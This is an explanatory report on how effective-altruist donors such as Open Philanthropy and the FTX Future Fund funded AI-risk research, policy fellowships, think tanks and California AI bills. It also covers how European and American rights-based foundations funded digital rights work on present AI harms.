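# Effective altruism's influence on AI policy, philanthropy and media, and the response of civil society funders

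## Effective altruism and rights-based funders up to 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape in Oxford around 2009 as a way of choosing between charities, and early on it favoured cheap, well-tested measures such as malaria nets and deworming pills. Since the mid-2010s, the movement's donors and staff have also supported much of the work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, including university research, policy fellowships, journalism and public campaigns. Digital rights groups (NGOs that defend privacy, equality and other fundamental rights against harmful uses of technology) began working on AI in the same years, with money from human rights and democracy foundations. Many of them object to the influence that EA donors have gained over AI policy, and some of their funders have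 looked for ways to respond.

### From malaria nets to AI

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and asking how much good each dollar did.

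Comparing two malaria charities this way is fairly easy, but comparing malaria with factory farming or nuclear war is much harder. For those comparisons, EA organisations assess each problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the scale of the problem, tractability is the chance that more work would noticeably reduce it, and neglectedness is how little money and effort others already spend on it. Neglectedness matters because EA organisations are deciding where the next dollar should go, and another donor adds little where many already give.

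The test can cut across specialists' categories. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, applied it to "neglected tropical diseases". Global health experts had coined that label to set certain diseases apart from malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis. Dalton put all of them in one calculation, since malaria too received little funding relative to the harm it did. Some EA members interviewed for the paper worried about this habit of outsiders overruling experts. One pointed out that hedge fund people had started GiveWell, the movement's charity evaluator, and that philosophers had started Giving What We Can.

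In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, judged that AI as a philanthropic cause had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness and reasonable tractability". By then he ran Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked grantmaker, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The phrase "extremely high" owes much to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. For longtermists, the worst outcomes are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because extinction also rules out everyone who might have lived later. Even a small reduction in such a risk can then take priority over distributing a great many bed nets. A fellow of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute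 told Taillandier and colleagues that EA had begun with fairly precise figures for the cost of saving a life, and that counting "astronomical" quantities of future welfare had then weakened the case for the malaria and deworming agenda.

Longtermism alone does not give a reason to prioritise AI, though. MacAskill has insisted that it is compatible with any empirical view about how best to improve the long-run future, so a longtermist could just as well fund defences against pandemics. Prioritising AI also requires the factual premise that machines far more capable than people may be on the way and that people may fail to control them. Anyone who thinks this could happen within twenty years can worry about it without being a longtermist, since most people now alive would be among the victims.

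That premise came from a small group of people. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but around 2005 its staff turned to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in the same decade. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of this field and its donors, Campos and Schiff credit the two institutes with most of the early influential articles and with vocabulary, such as "alignment", that researchers still use. They also record the criticism that only a minority of the members had a background in technical AI research.

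In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He wrote that he agreed with many of its more controversial views, but that he knew little about AI research and few of the people who ought to know better endorsed the institute. By 2015 he had changed his mind, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (a new non-profit on risks from advanced technology) and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He did not report that experts had come round, but he had decided that no academic field held the relevant expertise, so nobody clearly knew more about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

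Taillandier and colleagues rightly emphasise this episode. EA donors could rely on randomised trials in global health, but in AI they relied on the judgement of a few people, with what Karnofsky called a "hits-based" approach, in which one large success can make up for many failures. Many EA members were uneasy about the shift. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, had reservations about ranking existential risk above poverty, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy told the interviewers that the leadership's interest in such risks felt out of touch with the rest of the community.

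### Money, staff and ideas

Calling an organisation EA-linked can mean that it takes money from EA donors, that its staff come from the movement, or that it professes the movement's ideas. These meanings are easy to confuse because all three are often true at once, but an organisation can have one tie without the others. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which became one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees in AI. Russell describes AI safety as basic engineering, a view people can share without accepting longtermism.

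Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites *Time* magazine's finding that the company's early funders also had deep EA ties. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation's page on a grant to OpenAI, discloses that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that after almost seven years at the foundation he would join Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

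Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, Scribner notes. Anthropic does share the movement's worry about AI. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market flotation, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Despite this shared worry, several prominent old allies in AI safety publicly broke with the company before the flotation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

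Calling Anthropic "an EA company" is accurate for its early staff and some of its early money, but its leaders do not describe themselves that way. Critics do not always make these distinctions. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorts the employees made rich by the flotation into open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" and the "EA-curious". A label that broad would fit almost anyone who works on AI safety, and nobody could escape it by denying it. Outsiders can at least check the company's financial ties to effective altruism.

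### The first grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened an arm, GiveWell Labs, that could consider any kind of giving, and partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Karnofsky (2014) announced the new name in August 2014 in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and Karnofsky (2017) explained why in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. GiveWell recommended charities with solid evidence behind them to donors of every size. Open Philanthropy served a few very rich people, looked for large upsides and was comfortable with "debatable judgment calls", and he did not want those calls to damage GiveWell's reputation.

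Work on AI risk had funders before Open Philanthropy. MIRI relied on a small group of private donors, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI in 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a still-disputed grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. The foundation took no equity but got a board seat for Karnofsky, who planned to visit about once a week and would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance with one other board member. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years,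 OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks, and that close involvement with it would be very valuable.

This was a very large sum for the field. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought the real exchange was one of reputation, since a safety funder's backing gave OpenAI standing as a safety project. MIRI, which had been concerned with AI safety since before OpenAI existed, received an eighth as much that October, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

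Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over whether the OpenAI grant did harm by the donors' own standards. Critics within the field hold that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. Moskovitz replies that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little earlier, and that the foundation gained a say in its approach to safety. In an online discussion among EA members, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reread the 2016 correspondence with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Another replied that the right question was whether OpenAI, with less money, would have got far enough to win a billion dollars from Microsoft before its funds ran out.

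The second question remains open because nobody can know how events would have gone without the 2017 grant. The influence the foundation hoped for is easier to trace. Two of its advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, each led OpenAI's safety team for a time, and Campos and Schiff judge that their outlook shaped the organisation's first years. Both left after 2020, Amodei to start a competitor. If the grant bought influence, the foundation lost much of it within a few years of the last payment.

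Less conspicuous funding went to universities and think tanks. In mid-2021 the largest items in Open Philanthropy's AI budget were its own fellowships for machine learning researchers and its grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Karnofsky's colleagues had written in 2017 that much of their AI work aimed to build a field and a culture able to react to many possible futures, and these grants served that purpose.

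Few other funders had a recruiting tool like the movement's website 80,000 Hours, which advises graduates on "high-impact careers". Its advice on AI treated the shortage of relevant academic expertise as the problem to solve. Interviews by Taillandier and colleagues show how the movement steered one graduate student in computer science. He had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they clashed with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of future people, changed his mind, and he then rethought his career. A professor of computer science said that he might work on the subject if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could not support his students.

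For those who did choose it, EA donors paid for online courses, forums where people could publish research without formal peer review, and mentoring schemes such as SERI MATS, which paired newcomers with experienced researchers. Many graduates of this system went on to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No source gives a reliable count of how many people changed their career plans because of career advice, so its effect is hard to measure.

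### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known effective altruist in business, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and for nine months it rivalled Open Philanthropy. The fund's website named him as the main donor, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh (CryptoGlobe, 2022). At its launch, the fund promised at least $100 million that year and "in principle" up to $1 billion for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects (Marginal Revolution, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). The first area of interest on its list was the safe development of AI.

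The FTX Future Fund had all three ties. MacAskill helped to run it, as did Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the MIRI grant for Open Philanthropy. But much of its method was new. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes how the staff invited 21 part-time grantmakers to spend budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars each, at their own discretion, within about six months. The staff reasoned that large funders often do not hear of the best opportunities.

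FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 10 November the Future Fund's whole team resigned in an open letter, which Fortune (2022) quoted the next day. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to, and they condemned any deception by the company's leaders. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The EA Forum's entry *Future Fund* puts the fund's grants at around $100 million in all, though it is unclear from this figure how much of that money reached the grantees.

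The damage to the movement was partly reputational. It also led AI risk organisations, some of which had just made plans that relied on FTX money, to fall back on Open Philanthropy.

### Digital rights groups and the foundations behind them

In 2019, discussions of AI in Berlin tended to focus on different problems from those in San Francisco. European digital rights groups worried about police use of facial recognition, welfare offices that score claimants, recruitment software that profiles applicants, and a few companies holding most of the data. These are present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, and they fall most heavily on people with little power to complain.

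The Mott Foundation's *European AI Fund aims to help shape the future of artificial intelligence* describes how European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, experts and academics in 19 countries, worked with PICUM, a platform of groups that defend undocumented migrants, to map where European authorities use AI in migration control. One example was software that judges whether an asylum seeker's dialect matches the region they claim to come from. PICUM had done nothing on digital rights four or five years earlier. The mapping led to a coalition that lobbied for stronger protection of fundamental rights in the EU's draft AI Act. Catherine Miller, the director of the European AI Fund, which paid for part of this work, said that the more than 3,000 proposed amendments included nearly everything the groups had asked for. The amendments were still far from becoming law,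 but lawmakers were considering the groups' demands.

The money for such work came first from the United States. Julia Reinhardt surveyed other foundations for the European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* and dates the American "big push" to around 2017, the year of the OpenAI grant. Most of the foundations she studied had no dedicated AI programme. They extended existing programmes on human rights, journalism or democracy, and gave them broad names so that they could spend freely. The MacArthur Foundation's "Technology in the Public Interest" was its smallest programme, at a little over $5 million a year, about half of what OpenAI alone had been getting from Open Philanthropy.

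These foundations, too, mainly funded research at first. From 2017 to 2019 the Knight and Hewlett foundations, Luminate and the investor Reid Hoffman funded the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT, which combined research with grants to others. Most of them then moved towards funding advocacy and organisations that speak for affected communities. The police murder of George Floyd in 2020 pushed them further in this direction. Several foundations made founding grants to groups such as Black in AI and Data for Black Lives, which fight racial bias in AI and in the profession that builds it. MacArthur looked for new organisations to build up, many of them led by women of colour, because it believed that computer scientists and lawyers should not be the only people in the debate.

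European foundations had less to spend, typically €1–3 million a year across many grantees, and none of those Reinhardt interviewed had a programme with "AI" in its title. The European AI and Society Fund, which its founders called the European AI Fund, set out to fill that gap. It pools money from several foundations and makes grants on their behalf. A group of funders met at Mozilla's Berlin office in 2019, and the Network of European Foundations' *NEF Newsletter Issue2 2020* (2020) dates the fund's first gathering to the following winter. The fund launched publicly on 24 September 2020, according to a notice from Philea (2020), the association of European foundations. The seven founding members were the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator.

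They acted because the European Commission was about to write rules for AI, technology companies were lobbying hard, and NGOs and foundations had been "largely absent" from the discussion, as one expert told Alliance magazine. Their reasons were unrelated to effective altruism. Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund* called for civil society, "and not just big tech companies", to have a real say. Covid-19 added urgency because governments were quickly adopting contact tracing apps and vaccine certificates, and the fund's first grants outside its open call went to six organisations monitoring their adoption.

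In the summer of 2021 the fund still seems to have regarded Open Philanthropy as a colleague to learn from. Reinhardt picked it as one of four American foundations "of particular interest", along with Knight, MacArthur and McGovern, and spoke to Beckstead, who still worked at Open Philanthropy. Her report describes it as a funder of research into the risks of advanced AI, in the same neutral tone as the rest.

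### Choosing grants, judging them and answering for them

The funders differed mainly in what they decided first. EA donors chose the problem where the next dollar would have the most effect, then looked for people to work on it. The European fund started by identifying people whose views were missing from the debate, then worked out how to fund them.

The European AI Fund's first open call drew 220 applications from 28 countries. A committee of donors asked 32 applicants for full proposals, consulted five outside experts and chose 16 organisations. Each received between €50,000 and €150,000, for a total of €1.55 million. The grantees included familiar digital rights groups such as EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, as well as a patients' forum, an anti-racism network and a committee for the rights of sex workers. In the fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021), the staff admitted that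 an open call does not by itself produce a diverse field of applicants and that they had brought in the experts too late.

Nothing like this preceded Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger grant. It consulted widely, including with AI labs and safety organisations, but its view that OpenAI was one of the two groups that mattered most was based largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. To its credit, the foundation published this itself, but a selection committee would have asked those two advisers to recuse themselves.

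Neither kind of funder had a good way of knowing whether its money worked. Grants to prevent extinction are inherently hard to assess because the event has never happened and, if it never does, nobody can tell which grant helped. Campos and Schiff observe that donors therefore rely on indirect signs, and that which signs count depends on the theory a donor already holds. Some donors see a safety team inside an AI company as a success, while others see it as help for a reckless industry. EA donors make assessment harder but more honest by asking about counterfactual impact, or what would have happened without the grant.

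Rights-based funders mostly did not measure changes in discrimination and surveillance, although these are easier to observe. The European fund drew up a framework of objectives and indicators, but its goals were to strengthen organisations, increase their number and improve the connections between them. Miller's count of amendments measured influence on a text. The fund's first grants, of 12 to 18 months, were too short to show whether fewer people lost benefits to a faulty algorithm.

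Both kinds of funder answered mainly to their donors. Open Philanthropy's board in 2017 had five members, including Moskovitz, Tuna and Karnofsky. It had chosen to be a limited liability company, which left it free to back political causes and spared it a non-profit's tax filings, though the foundations that paid out the grants still filed theirs. It partly made up for this by publishing its reasoning, often at length and with its doubts. The European fund's steering committee also consisted of donors, and the people harmed by AI systems had no vote on it. But by the summer of 2021 the fund had ten donors with different interests, and no single donor could set its direction or end it by going bankrupt.

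Open Philanthropy warned early on, in a footnote to its OpenAI grant, that an organisation which gets most of its money from one funder may become "accountable primarily to us". It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other donors, but added that this was less true of its other AI grantees.

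## Fellowships, think tanks and bills in the United States, 2022–2026

Open Philanthropy's warning about dependence applied especially well to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Several people who worked at CSET later became important in AI policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET and led its research on the AI workforce, started the fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

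In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot traced the idea for Horizon to his time recruiting for CSET in 2019. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He knew of very few programmes that would train technical people for policy work. Since he had no non-profit of his own, Open Philanthropy incubated a trial and spent almost $3 million on the first class of fellows in 2022. Horizon then became independent, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy.

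### From a grant to a desk in Congress

Horizon pays its fellows' salaries out of donations, so a host office gets an expert for a year at no cost. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million in 2023 from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures, about 39% of the total. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That money is hard to trace because the foundation passes on donations for many of the richest people in technology. A profile by fundsforNGOs says that Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and that it accepts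 no government or corporate money.

Horizon also chooses the fellows. Its call for the 2027 class, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applicants need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology but don't need policy experience. From January to March, fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write a memo for it. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

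Fellows then choose which potential hosts to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers. Past hosts include the Departments of State and Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on competition with China, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, where they stay for six months on a base salary of $78,000. Other fellows stay for a year, with a possible second term, on $130,000 or more.

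Once a fellow starts work, the host sets the tasks. Most of Zwetsloot's examples from the first two years have little to do with human extinction. They include auditing AI tools for equity, studying Russian biotechnology and helping to run the government's programme of free Covid tests.

Horizon says over 90% of its fellowship alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Some stayed in the offices that had hosted them. The programme is growing. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January 2026, lists more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows due that year. A newer scheme, the Career Accelerator, offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to move into AI policy. Horizon was still recruiting for federal agencies in the summer of 2026,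 weeks before Forlini reported on the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism.

A donor who wants Congress to take catastrophic risk seriously may only need to fund more people who understand advanced AI, without telling them what to write, if such people tend to share the donor's worry. Nobody has measured that correlation, and it may be weak. Krystal Jackson, one of the fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded in 2022, had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau and organised for Data for Black Lives, a grantee of rights-based foundations. According to the Examiner, other fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

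### What Politico found in Congress

Politico brought these placements to wide attention in October 2023, when Congress was holding its first big round of meetings on AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's reporting, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators chosen by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to help him prepare AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

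Critics cited in Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from more immediate, binding rules for technology companies. Lazzaro went further and called the influence covert. That is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had named the 2022 fellows and their hosts on its website and disclosed there that it also gave grants to some of the host organisations. Few voters, though, would have known to look for this information.

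The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro and the Examiner both cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets non-profits pay people who work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called it a conflict of interest. He told the Examiner that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the industry's rules.

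Stretton's phrase covers both a financial interest and an interest in seeing a particular view of AI prevail. Moskovitz, Horizon's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by the time he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Until then, he stood to gain or lose personally from AI rules. Most foundations that pay for policy work have the second kind of interest, which selling shares cannot remove.

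### The fellow in Senator Heinrich's office

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the Berlin digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite what has become a standard example: Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy with Schumer, including the "Insight Forums" at which senators heard from executives and researchers. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels" between EA organisations and key policymakers.

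The facts are right, and they do establish access. Open Philanthropy's biography of Katz says he supported Heinrich's work on technology and energy and the Senate AI Caucus. Katz, whose salary came from an EA donor, was therefore working on AI in Heinrich's office a year before that office became important.

It is unclear whether Katz changed anything in Heinrich's office. Heinrich had co-founded the AI Caucus in 2019, so he was interested in AI before Katz arrived. This probably explains both why an AI fellow wanted to work for him and why Schumer picked him. The same goes for the other two senators in Politico's report. Fellows choose their hosts, and ambitious ones will choose offices that are likely to matter. Katz was also not the only outside fellow to work on AI there. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, a list of placements by an older fellowship programme, shows that Julie Lin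 joined Heinrich's office in June 2022 to work on AI ethics, automation and data privacy, among other things. Her placement is as good evidence that privacy concerns had a channel into the office as Katz's is for concerns about existential risk.

The Senate group's roadmap of May 2024 does not look like a victory for either. Its most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year, and it left most regulation to the committees. Müller and Spielkamp do not show that Katz influenced policy, since they offer no draft he wrote, no colleague's account and no position that Heinrich took up after Katz arrived.

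The Examiner's example of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also fails to show that a fellow influenced legislation. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon's own profiles are better evidence, because one credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls". Many in the EA movement want such controls on chips for China, but so do many national security hawks outside the movement.

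### RAND and President Biden's executive order

The evidence about RAND is stronger because it concerns a policy that took effect, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training and safety tests to the government, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards.

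In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the report in a letter to Matheny in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also wrote that the order contained all six policy recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. But a RAND spokesperson had described the institute's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Examiner, however, Matheny said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.

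So RAND helped to write part of the order, but its donors' role is less clear. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. This was a small sum for an institute funded mainly by government contracts, but enough to pay for many AI researchers. RAND probably had more to say about the subject as a result. Cruz's letter contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any clause.

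The letter is also partisan and careless. Cruz calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been, and he treats the order's safety standards as a plan to censor Americans. His list of personal ties is more accurate. Matheny was one of the five trustees of the body that oversees Anthropic and sat on Horizon's board while running an institute that hosted Horizon's fellows. The same few people kept meeting in different roles, and an official who wanted a second opinion on AI risk could easily have ended up asking another grantee of the same foundation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

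While Matheny was in the White House, he made a similar appointment, bringing in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 personnel law. Documents that the Examiner obtained under freedom of information law show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although Open Philanthropy had provided most of CSET's funding. Buchanan became one of the main people who wrote the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

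Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that his ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Donors generally exert this kind of influence by finding like-minded people and helping them get further than they would have alone.

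### Horizon's defence and the shortage of experts

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning. Horizon takes no policy positions, and its rules require it to refuse money from anyone who appears to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. It says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Examiner's count. Asked about fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

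This is a good answer to the charge that donors instruct the fellows, for which nobody has produced evidence. It is a weaker answer to the worry about selection, because Horizon decides which technologies matter and who is good enough, and its founder came from a think tank that depended on the same foundation. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon would have to raise money from a wide range of sources, but that year Good Ventures gave it more than four times what it had spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

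Horizon's best argument is that Congress needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that under 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It also quotes Cruz, who later became so hostile to the fellows, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Little had improved three years after Politico's series. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found in October 2026 that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, and he was looking for a fellow to fill the job. In other offices, AI is one of many issues a staff member covers, and most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, most of whom are hired by the majority party.

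Outside money also paid for government staff long before EA donors took an interest. TechCongress sent its 16th class, 15 technologists, to House and Senate offices in 2026. In *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group in Washington, objected to Schmidt Futures indirectly paying several staff in the White House science office. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who was heavily invested in AI companies at the time. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

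These precedents show that Horizon did nothing unusual, but not that it did nothing wrong, and Stretton's objection would apply to most of them. Corporate lobbying also involves much more money. By Lazzaro's figures, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone, more than twice what the tax filings record for Horizon over three years. Zwetsloot himself does not regard fellowships as a lasting solution. He thinks government needs permanent in-house expertise, and if Congress paid for its own experts, who else paid them would matter much less.

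### New think tanks and their lobbyists

Think tanks and campaign groups can openly advocate for the policies they want, whereas fellows work for their hosts. Several new ones opened in Washington in 2023 (Matsakis, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, October 2023), and most had some tie to effective altruism.

Some of the ties were financial and others were personal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies how to reduce the risks of the most advanced AI systems, was funded by Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation had no such grant and was funded by its co-founder Eric Gastfriend, who had also co-founded an EA student group at Harvard. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute had once helped run a project to set up EA groups at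 every college, but by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement. His institute's first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

Colson's institute was about two months old and had already met with two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets such as Axios and Vox had covered its polls and research. Matsakis places these groups in the same broad ideological tradition, despite their policy differences, and thinks lawmakers should also hear from people outside it. She could not have reached that view from grant records alone, because neither Gastfriend nor Colson would have appeared in them.

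### Three state bills on frontier AI

The Center for AI Safety, another grantee of Open Philanthropy, registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. Its political arm, the Action Fund, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill by proposing it and campaigning for it, while a legislator carries it.

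The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and a very large amount of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's failures led to a disaster, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, judged that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

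The other two sponsors make it hard to call SB 1047 simply an EA bill. Economic Security California Action belongs to a national group that campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, a clear case of present harms. On the other side, Mozilla, a founding member of the European AI Fund, joined the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in raising concerns about the bill's effect on openly shared models.

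Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in part, as a digital rights group might have, that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The same two allies sponsored it, joined by the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects employee whistleblowers. It omits the earlier bill's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

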